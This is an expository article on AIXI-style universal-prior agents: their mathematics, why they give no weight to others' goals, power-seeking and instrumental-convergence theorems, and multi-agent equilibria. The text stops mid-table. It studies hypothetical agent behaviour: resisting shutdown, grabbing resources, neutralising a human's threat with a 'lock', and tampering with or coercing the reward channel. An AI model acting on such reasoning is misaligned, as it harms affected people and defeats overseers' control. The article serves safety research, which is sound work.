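# Universal-prior agents: how they behave, why they ignore the goals of others, and how they might be made safer

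## How an agent with a universal prior works

A universal-prior agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that initially assigns some probability to every computable world, with more to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, but it is defined precisely enough to prove theorems about how it would act, and researchers use it as a stand-in for a very capable machine that pursues reward.

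The predictive part of the theory is older than AIXI. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a way to forecast any sequence by averaging over all the programs that could have produced it. Hutter added actions and rewards, first in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* in 2000 and then in a 2005 book. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) presents the theory in a textbook for late undergraduates.

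### Actions, percepts and rewards

AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent, which means it learns from a numerical reward. In each cycle $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all earlier actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every history. An environment $\nu$ assigns a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ to each possible percept, given the history and the latest action.

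Here, the environment is everything between the agent's action and its percept, including physics, the wiring that delivers the reward, and any other people or machines. The agent is separate from the environment. Leike (2016) calls this the dualistic model in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* and points out that it fits a program playing chess but often fails for real agents, which are part of the world they act on.

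Much of reinforcement learning also assumes that the next percept depends only on the last percept and action. AIXI allows it to depend on the whole history, so strictly speaking no situation repeats.

The agent tries to maximise future reward, and later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from cycle $t$ onward is

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots).$$

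The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the return between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the average return that policy $\pi$ earns in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 44 cycles carry 99 per cent of the weight; at $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes 459 cycles. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, used a finite lifetime without discounting, and used chess to explain why an agent should look ahead. If reward arrives only when a game is won, an agent that cares only about the next reward will play terribly.

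An agent that knew the true environment, which the literature calls $\mu$, would only need to plan. It would alternate between averaging over the environment's possible responses and maximising over its own actions, up to the horizon. Hutter calls this informed agent AI$\mu$. AIXI plans in the same way, but uses a belief about $\mu$ in place of $\mu$ itself. Comparing the two helps diagnose AIXI's faults, because false beliefs cannot explain a fault that AI$\mu$ shares.

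### Programs as hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses about the world are computer programs that read the agent's actions and output percepts. Infinitely many programs fit any finite history, so the agent needs some way to rank them.

Hutter's course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence* give two ways to continue the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The rule $x_i = i$ gives 5 as the next number, while the rule $x_i = i^4 - 10i^3 + 35i^2 - 49i + 24$ gives 29. Almost everyone prefers 5 because its rule has fewer arbitrary parts. Solomonoff's theory quantifies this preference by measuring the length of programs.

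The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. Fix a universal machine $U$, that is, a reference computer that can imitate every other computer. The complexity of an object $x$ is the length $\ell(p)$, in bits, of the shortest program $p$ that makes $U$ print it:

$$K(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

A string of a million ones has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself.

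A program of length $\ell$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight. This is the probability of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a closed box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. A code that first separates vegetables from fruit gives the carrot the codeword 0 and the two fruits 10 and 11, so their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A code with one letter per object gives each a probability of 1/3. AIXI's beliefs depend on the choice of universal machine in the same way that these probabilities depend on the code.

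Adding up all the hypotheses with their weights produces the universal mixture, $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi):

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

The left side is the probability of the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which the mixture does not predict. $\mathcal{M}$ is roughly the set of computable environments. Strictly, it is somewhat larger, because a program need only approximate an environment's probabilities from below, and the environment may leave some probability unassigned. $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$, and the last factor is the probability of those percepts under $\nu$. Leike notes that one can define the same mixture directly over programs, by adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ for every program $p$ that prints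 the percepts $e_{1:t}$ when it reads the actions $a_{1:t}$.

Learning is then just Bayes' rule. After a history, the belief in $\nu$ is its starting weight, times the probability it gave to the percepts so far, divided by the total for all hypotheses:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})}.$$

If a deterministic program predicts one percept wrongly, its weight falls to zero permanently. A probabilistic hypothesis can lose weight without being ruled out. Suppose two hypotheses have weights 2/3 and 1/3, and the first gave probability 1/2 to the percept that arrives, while the second gave it probability 1. Their weights are now equal. This reweighting is AIXI's only learning mechanism. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, compares it to Karl Popper's picture of science as conjecture and refutation.

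This works very well for plain prediction, where nothing the predictor does affects the sequence. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared errors of the mixture's forecasts for a binary sequence sum to at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ over all time. If the true source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347, however long the sequence runs. Because the total stays finite over infinitely many forecasts, the errors must approach zero.

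### The AIXI rule

AIXI takes the action that is optimal in the mixture. Written out to a distant last cycle $m$, the rule is

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\big[\gamma^t r_t + \cdots + \gamma^m r_m\big]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $p$ that, fed the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, prints output beginning with the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ (the asterisk allows for further output). The actions and percepts before cycle $t$ have already happened, so a program that contradicts them contributes nothing. The square bracket contains the discounted rewards of one possible future. Each sum over $e$ averages over what the environment might return, and each $\max$ encodes the assumption that the agent will also choose well later, once it has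 seen more. The $\arg\max$ selects the action with the highest total. The formula omits the divisor in Bayes' rule and the constant that scales returns, because both are the same for every action.

Hutter's original formula has the same form, with $\gamma = 1$. As $m$ grows, the discounted version approaches the rule for an agent with no fixed end.

In a toy case with only three programs, of 2, 4 and 5 bits, the weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32. The agent faces a lamp and two levers, and can pull one lever per cycle.

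| Program | Weight | Lamp | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Belief once the lamp lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | on | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2/3 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | on | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1/3 |

Before the agent sees the lamp, it assigns the 2-bit program a probability of 8/11. The lamp then lights, which refutes that program. The other two programs keep their ratio of two to one, so their probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3.

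The left lever has the higher expected next reward. It gives 0.6 under both surviving programs, while the right lever gives $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.9) = 0.5$ on average. But pulling the right lever once shows the agent which program is true. If the reward is 0.9, the agent stays with right, and if it is 0.3, the agent goes back to left and gets 0.6 per cycle. Its expected reward after the first pull is therefore 0.7 per cycle. Trying right has a value of $(1-\gamma)(0.5) + \gamma(0.7) = 0.5 + 0.2\gamma$, compared with 0.6 for staying with left, so the agent tries right if $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2.

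The agent explores without a built-in curiosity drive. It explores when it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it gives up by exploring, and stops when it expects to lose more than it gains. It will act as if the less likely program were true when enough reward is at stake.

### Learning the value of what it does

With $\gamma = 0.4$, trying the right lever is worth 0.58, so the agent pulls left. It receives 0.6, as both programs predicted, so their shares stay at 2/3 and 1/3 and the agent faces the same choice in the next cycle. If the 5-bit program is the true one, the agent will keep receiving 0.6 forever, even though the right lever pays 0.9. The informed agent pulls right from the start.

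Patience helps only up to a point. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent tries the right lever as long as its belief in the generous program is above 1/11. If that program had needed 8 bits instead of 5, the belief would be 1/17, and the patient agent would never try the lever either.

The general theorem behind this is on-policy value convergence. Leike proves that for any policy $\pi$ and any true environment $\mu$ in the class,

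$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 as the history grows, provided that $\pi$ is the policy that produced the history. The argument is short. The mixture contains $\mu$ with some positive weight $w(\mu)$, so it gives every set of histories at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, and it can never rule out something that might really happen. By a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962, the mixture's forecasts must then merge with the true ones: the largest disagreement about the probability of any future event shrinks to zero. A value is an average of returns between 0 and 1, so two values cannot differ by more than that disagreement.

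All of this concerns the future under $\pi$. In the lever example, the agent is right that left is worth 0.6, so the theorem holds, but it doesn't limit how wrong the agent may be about a policy it doesn't follow. Leike states explicitly that the agent need not converge to the optimal policy, because it may underrate an alternative, never try it as a result, and so never discover the mistake.

Hutter had already seen that the bounds for prediction would not carry over to action. He considers an environment in which only one of a very large number of actions is correct. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, but an agent learns only that its attempt failed. Whatever order the agent tries the actions in, the correct one may come last, so the number of errors can grow like $2^{K(\mu)}$ rather than $K(\mu)$. If $K(\mu)$ is 20 bits, the agent may need about a million attempts.

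In another of his examples, the first action determines whether the agent gets reward 1 forever or reward 0 forever, and nothing beforehand indicates which action leads to which reward. The informed agent always chooses the right action. Any agent that doesn't know the environment, including AIXI, gets reward 0 forever in one of the two versions, so doing worse than the informed agent is not by itself evidence of a flaw in AIXI.

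### Why study an agent that nobody can run

In his 2000 paper, Hutter named uncomputability as the model's major drawback. The problem starts with $K$, the complexity of an object. Searching for shorter programs that produce the object can lower the estimate of $K$, but no general procedure can determine whether a shorter one remains to be found.

AIXI is harder still to compute. A quantity is limit computable if some program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved that AIXI is not limit computable by default, contrary to what *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) had stated. The 2015 paper also showed that for any margin $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, there is a limit-computable agent whose expected reward under the mixture is within $\varepsilon$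 of the maximum. This does not make such an agent practical. Even AIXI*tl*, Hutter's cut-down version of AIXI, needs computing time that doubles with each extra bit of program length it allows.

Hutter defends AIXI as a proposed definition of the AI problem, useful because people can examine it before anyone solves the problem. He argues that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a machine that drives a car or survives in nature, because nobody has said precisely what those problems are.

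In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call AIXI a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven systems. They build a different universal agent that predicts its own returns directly, without modeling the environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, treats universal AI as the endpoint of a scale of machine intelligence and describes that endpoint as theoretically well understood.

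Hutter's 2003 claim that there are strong arguments for AIXI being the most intelligent unbiased agent possible seems generous, since Leike's thesis has undermined the optimality results that supported it. AIXI's conduct is still worth studying because AIXI plans without error from explicit beliefs toward an explicit objective. If such an agent does harm, more computing power would not have prevented it, and the cause has to lie in the agent's definition: the reward, the prior, the line between agent and world, or the way the agent explores.

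## Why the agent gives no weight to the goals of others

AIXI maximises only its own expected reward. It may learn exactly what people want, and it may help or harm them, but it never acts for their sake. This indifference comes from its objective, so more evidence or better beliefs would not remove it.

### Other people as part of the environment

Suppose an agent runs a pump and gets more reward when a tank holds more water. A farmer downstream needs some of that water for a crop. AIXI's formula has no separate term for the farmer. He is part of the environment, along with the river and the pump, and a program that predicts the agent's percepts well has to account for him.

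Let $g$ be the farmer's goal and $b$ his next act. Under a hypothesis $\nu$ that includes him, the probability of the next percept is

$$\nu(e \mid ha) = \sum_b P(b \mid g, h, a)\,P(e \mid b, h, a).$$

The goal helps to predict the act, and the act helps to predict the percept. The agent then values each of its own actions by

$$Q_\nu(h,a) = \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\nu(hae, a')\big],$$

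where $r$ is the reward in the percept $e$. AIXI uses the same expression with the mixture $\xi$ in place of $\nu$. So $g$ can affect the choice, but only by changing which percepts the agent expects. If the crop fails and this changes no later reward, the failure has no effect on any $Q$.

More generally, if two environments assign the same probabilities to percepts after every history and action, every policy has the same value in both. AIXI therefore has no preference between them, even if a field beyond the reach of its sensors is green in one and dead in the other. The informed agent would have no preference either, so ignorance doesn't explain AIXI's indifference.

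Potapov and Rodionov (2013) describe this gap between knowing a goal and acting on it in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*. They accept that AIXI can reconstruct models of other agents and will need them to predict well, but note the "inability of pure AIXI agent to use somebody else's values", even when its model of the environment contains those values. Similarly, a chess program predicts its opponent's moves better by assuming that the opponent wants to win, but it still plays to beat the opponent.

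The agent may take a long time to learn good models of people. Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, expected that an agent without built-in knowledge of other minds would need to interact for a very long time to reconstruct them. This delay limits how well the agent can trade with the farmer or deceive him, but even after it has learned to model him, it gives his goals no weight in its choices.

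### What cooperation depends on

If action A takes all the water and ruins the farmer's crop but gives the agent a value of 0.90, while action B leaves the farmer enough and gives 0.89, the agent chooses A. It would do the same if a thousand farms depended on the river, because its comparison doesn't include the size of the loss.

Now suppose the farmer can respond to A by cutting the agent's reward to zero, and that he succeeds with probability $p$. Action A is then worth $0.90(1-p)$, and the agent switches to B once

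$$p > 1 - \frac{0.89}{0.90} \approx 0.011.$$

A threat with a little over a one per cent chance of success is enough to save the crop. But the threshold depends on how much the agent gives up by cooperating. If B yielded only 0.45, the farmer's threat would need a better than even chance of success.

| What the farmer can do | Value of A | Value of B | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.89 | A |
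| Cut the reward to zero, with probability 0.005 | 0.8955 | 0.89 | A |
| Cut the reward to zero, with probability 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.89 | B |
| The same, but a lock that costs the agent 0.002 would stop him | 0.898 with the lock | 0.89 | A, with the lock |
| Offer a payment worth 0.02 for the water | 0.90 | 0.91 | B |

The row with the lock is the worrying one because the agent would give up as much as 0.01 to get rid of the threat. Taking the water safely is worth 0.01 more to it than sharing. In a footnote to *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong makes the general point that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once it no longer served the AI's purpose.

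Discounting weakens threats further. Suppose A gives a reward of 0.90 per cycle and B gives 0.89, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and the farmer is certain to cut the reward to zero permanently $n$ cycles after the agent chooses A. Then A is worth $0.90(1-0.99^n)$, which exceeds 0.89 once $n$ reaches 448, so a threat that takes at least that long to carry out does not deter the agent, even if it is certain.

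In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue that the gains from trade give a powerful AI system a reason to cooperate with people only while trade is the easiest way to get what people have. They report and answer Hall's argument that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to reap those gains, and Waser's similar argument that cooperation is useful for almost any goal. They think it is reasonable to assume that trade is the easiest way for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but not for one that can take the same resources by force.

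Instrumental cooperation is still worth having. Much ordinary commerce works this way, and an agent that keeps its bargains because breaking them would leave it worse off can be a reliable partner for years. But the farmer's safety depends on his bargaining position, which can change. If the other party is also a universal agent, their behavior is much harder to predict.

### Can any goal go with high intelligence?

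According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is right, an agent need not come to care about the farmer, however intelligent it is.

Armstrong argues that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could not function. He therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is simple enough to handle and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

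Armstrong's theoretical example is AIXI. For any measurable goal, one can construct a signal that rewards the agent for reaching the states the goal describes, and AIXI's methods of learning and planning work with any reward signal. To get from this uncomputable agent to one that could exist, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being with unlimited resources that has to design a physical machine to pursue its goal. If this being could succeed, the machine it designs is possible, even though the being itself is not.

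A sceptic can deny that such a machine exists for every goal, since nobody has shown that one does. Armstrong answers that the sceptic must then believe that, for some goal, no human society could design an efficient machine to pursue it, even with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to succeed. That seems hard to believe for goals such as filling a tank or collecting stamps.

The opposing view, which Armstrong attributes to Kornai, builds on Gewirth's argument that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. AIXI looks like a counterexample, because its definition is complete and contains no such requirement. Gewirth's defenders could answer that AIXI is not an agent in their sense, but that would not protect the farmer.

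Strictly, AIXI only shows that high intelligence can be combined with any reward *signal*. If the designer wants a full tank and the signal comes from a gauge, AIXI pursues high readings on the gauge, and it may find it easier to control the signal than to pump water. Armstrong mentions in a footnote that measuring a goal raises subtle problems, but sets them aside. These problems don't support the claim that intelligence brings morality, but they mean that "any goal" overstates the range of goals AIXI itself can have. Armstrong also says that his arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build.

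### Why most goals favour resources

The agent's indifference would be fairly harmless if it had no use for the things people have. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an agent usually would have a use for them. He identified several "drives", meaning tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. They include protecting itself, protecting its goals from modification and acquiring resources.

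Omohundro (2008) begins with a robot built to play chess. Without special precautions, it will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016) explains in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the robot will protect itself because it can't play chess once it is off. It will seek resources because it needs computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, as *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out.

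Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that certain means help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. It is harder to say whether AIXI would protect its own existence than whether it would seek resources, because its model cannot properly represent its own death.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalized the claim about resources. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's state doesn't affect the sum. If the agent can extract resources from such a region without any lasting loss, and doing so would let it get more utility from other regions than it could without those resources, then every optimal plan extracts some resources from that region.

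The proof is nearly immediate. A plan that leaves the region alone can do no better than the best plan without the region's resources, and a better plan is available. The result also holds if the agent cares slightly about the region. If its utility for the region can vary by at most $\Delta u$, it still extracts resources whenever the gain elsewhere exceeds $\Delta u$. In the pump example, an agent that gives the crop a weight of 0.005 still ruins it, because doing so gains the agent 0.01.

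The theorem is weaker than it may sound, since taking a single bucket of water would satisfy it. To show how far the agent might go, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a toy world, the Bit Universe. Its regions contain 0s and 1s, and the agent wants 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. If the agent is indifferent to a region of eight bits, and the other regions contain at least eight 0s, every optimal plan burns at least seven of the bits in the indifferent region.

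Caring about the region does not stop the agent from destroying part of it either. Suppose the region, considered on its own, starts with four 0s and four 1s. The agent burns two of the 0s and uses the energy to turn the other two into 1s, which leaves six 1s and two destroyed bits. Any inhabitants who wanted the original pattern have lost it, even though the agent valued their region and improved it by its own standard.

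The model assumes that the agent knows exactly how the world works, that nothing happens by chance, and that the agent is outside the universe it acts on. That makes it closer to the informed agent than to AIXI.

### Does the agent seek power?

Other theorems address how common such incentives are across different goals. The best-known paper is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They measure the power of a state by the best value the agent could achieve from it, averaged over possible reward functions and excluding the state's own reward. They then compare states by swapping the rewards between them. For example, a patient agent can end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six orders, so the agent does better by staying on in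 the other four.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) strongly criticises this kind of counting. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would favour entering the network. One could object that the agent would treat all those states alike, but then counting states was never a good guide to what it would do. Thorstad also doubts that we can learn from facts about swapped rewards how an agent with particular rewards will behave.

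Another of Thorstad's objections has less force against AIXI. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So an agent can find something useful for its goals without being willing to do anything to get it. AIXI has no such competing values, so it would rob the bank if its beliefs implied that doing so had the highest expected reward.

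The objection is still right that an agent will seek power only if it expects to gain from it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent whose current value is 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 from taking over the river. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, it will try only if its chance of success exceeds 99.9 per cent. A bounded reward therefore discourages risky attempts to take power, but not safe precautions that take little effort, and an agent that can overpower everyone else with near certainty may regard a takeover as one of these precautions.

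This fits the conclusion of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025). Tarsney works with decision trees and agents with arbitrary final goals, and he finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most of them. But he also proves that no such notion of power ranks every pair of options, so in many situations it can't be used to predict what an agent will do without more information about its goals. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Tarsney criticises the earlier theorems for assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. AIXI does maximise such a sum, though its environments need not have the small, fixed set of states that Turner and colleagues assume.

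AIXI may have a further reason to keep its options open. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI starts out uncertain about the reward function as well as the dynamics of the world. An agent that does not yet know which states give reward has some reason to avoid losing access to any of them.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, go further and claim that universal agents seek power intrinsically, without needing it for later reward. They study Self-AIXI, a variant that learns a mixture $\zeta$ of policies to predict its own actions in place of planning over every future. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a sequence of actions $z$ can carry about the future history $h$. It is high where the agent can bring about many distinguishable outcomes. Their central equation has roughly the form

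$$\text{variational empowerment} = I(z;h) - \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i),$$

where $I$ is the information term and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's self-model is from the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Learning drives this distance to zero, and Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

That conclusion does not seem to follow. If the agent's actions can produce eight distinguishable outcomes in one room and only two in another, its empowerment is 3 bits in the first room and 1 bit in the second. Learning can reduce the distance to zero in either room, so the left side of the equation becomes 3 bits in the first and 1 bit in the second. This process does not send the agent to the room with more outcomes. AIXI goes there only if it expects more reward there, which is the ordinary instrumental reason for seeking empowerment.

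The result also assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, that computation is unlimited and that the agent can approximate empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments. They add a term to Self-AIXI's choice rule, weighted by $\lambda$ and meant to push the agent toward the optimal policy. As printed, a positive $\lambda$ pushes the agent away from that policy, because it lowers the score of actions that the optimal policy favours more than $\zeta$ does. Their appendix makes $\lambda$ positive in one place and negative in another. They have not shown that AIXI has a real bonus for empowerment, though an agent with one might well seek power for its own sake.

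### Would a reward for human welfare help?

The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on how people are doing. In the pump example, one could subtract an amount $w$ from the value of A if the crop fails. If $w$ is above 0.01, the agent leaves the farmer his water. The remedy can work if the reward includes a large enough penalty for the harm.

But the farmer still matters to the agent only through the reward. The agent still ignores a neighbour's losses if nobody measures them. It has a reason to produce good measurements for the people whom the designers do measure, but those measurements can be good even when the people's lives are not. Suppose the reward is a rating that the farmer submits every evening. If irrigating his field well earns the agent 0.89 and frightening him into giving top marks earns 0.90, the agent will frighten him.

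Potapov and Rodionov expected this. Assigning AIXI's rewards by hand, according to what people truly value, was supposed to make the agent care about its users, but they write that it may still seize the reward channel or force people to submit high values. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) report a related result by Daniel Dewey, that an agent that depends on human users for its reward will seek to replace them with a mechanism that delivers reward more reliably.

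Maximising reward would also maximise human welfare if the two were equal whatever the agent did, including tampering with the measuring equipment. AIXI's definition doesn't guarantee this, because the process that produces the reward is part of the environment, where the agent can act on it. While the ratings are honest, "reward follows welfare" and "reward follows the submitted rating" may fit the history equally well. If the second is true, an agent that learns this can also try to earn reward by influencing the rating directly.

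Defining welfare is also a problem. Potapov and colleagues doubted that anyone could specify friendliness precisely in advance as a value function. Potapov and Rodionov concluded that the agent should value states of the world, and that rewards should only teach it which states to value.

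## When several universal agents share one environment

Suppose a second AIXI runs its own pump on the river. Each agent's reward now depends on how much water the other takes, so each has a reason to predict the other. There are proofs that, under strong assumptions, such agents can learn to predict each other and that their behaviour reaches an equilibrium. But a simple game shows that the equilibrium need not be good for everyone.

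### The grain of truth problem

AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. No program can do this for AIXI's own choices, so an environment containing another AIXI is not among its hypotheses. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the usual learning guarantee does not apply in this case, because it requires the agent to give the true environment nonzero probability. The two agents may still predict each other well, but no theorem guarantees that they will.

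An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other agents actually do. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that agents with such beliefs approach a Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, provided each agent knows its own payoffs, sees the others' moves and acts optimally on its beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

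Finding beliefs that qualify is hard. If agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. Agent 2 then has to add this new policy to its own hypotheses, which may change agent 2's best policy, and so on. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best policies of agents who hold beliefs over that class.

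Small classes of this kind do exist, for example in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one agent's points, which can be divided by 3 to fit the usual range of 0 to 1.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a class of policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. One policy in the class has no fixed round and defects only if the opponent has defected. If an agent expects to face any one of these policies, its best reply is another member of the class.

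The class no longer contains an agent's best policy if one adds tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. An agent that has defected may now want to offer cooperation again to find out whether its opponent will return to it, and a policy that does this is outside the class. Leike and colleagues call this problem typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

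### How a reflective oracle closes the loop

Leike and colleagues solved the problem for a very large class with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and others had introduced in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers one type of question, even if no program could compute the answers.

Here each question consists of a program $T$ that can toss coins, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$. The oracle must answer yes if $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with probability above $p$, and no if $T$ outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$. The oracle is reflective because $T$ may consult the same oracle while it runs.

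Programs can query the oracle about themselves without creating a paradox, because the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random, when the probability exactly equals the threshold $p$. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. The only consistent option for this program is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.

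Programs can also run forever without any output, which leaves some probability unassigned. The oracle may assign that probability to either output. A program can then find the completed probability to any precision by querying the oracle at $p = 1/2$, then at $1/4$ or $3/4$, and so on.

The agent's hypotheses are now all the environments, completed in this way, that a coin-tossing program with access to the oracle can produce. They include every computable environment. The agent predicts with a mixture of all its hypotheses, and this mixture is also one of the hypotheses. Only the agent's policy is still missing.

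To choose between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the agent uses a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big],$$

where $V$ is the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. It asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.90 and $\beta$ is worth 0.89, the probability is 0.505, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the two values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal.

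A program with the oracle can therefore carry out the agent's policy, so the class includes environments that contain such agents. Each agent has a grain of truth even when the other agents are just as powerful. These agents plan as AIXI does, but over a larger set of hypotheses.

Leike and colleagues also proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their method searches through partial oracles, each of which answers the first $k$ questions to a precision of $2^{-k}$. A finite check shows whether each partial oracle is consistent so far. The search extends the consistent ones and backtracks from dead ends, and its answers eventually settle.

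All the agents must use the same oracle, which is a strong assumption. The definition leaves some answers open, so two reflective oracles can disagree about the same program. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend the 2016 results but find a shared oracle hard to justify. They suggest, more speculatively, that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

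### From prediction to equilibrium

If the agents' priors have a grain of truth, each agent's forecasts converge to the truth along the history the agents actually produce. This proves the claim about prediction for agents that share an oracle, but it does not imply that they reach an equilibrium.

Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game where agent 1 wins if both agents choose the same side of a coin and agent 2 wins if they differ. Suppose agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while agent 2 always chooses heads. Agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always choosing heads, and agent 2 could win them all by choosing the opposite of agent 1's next move. Neither agent changes its policy if it starts with a dogmatic prior, which makes it expect zero reward forever after any deviation. They come to predict each other correctly, but their play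 never approaches a Nash equilibrium.

This can happen only because the agents do not know the rules of the game. The table shows how the results depend on what they know and how they choose. An $\varepsilon$-best response is a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible against the others' actual policies. If every agent plays one, their policies form an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

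| What the agents know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
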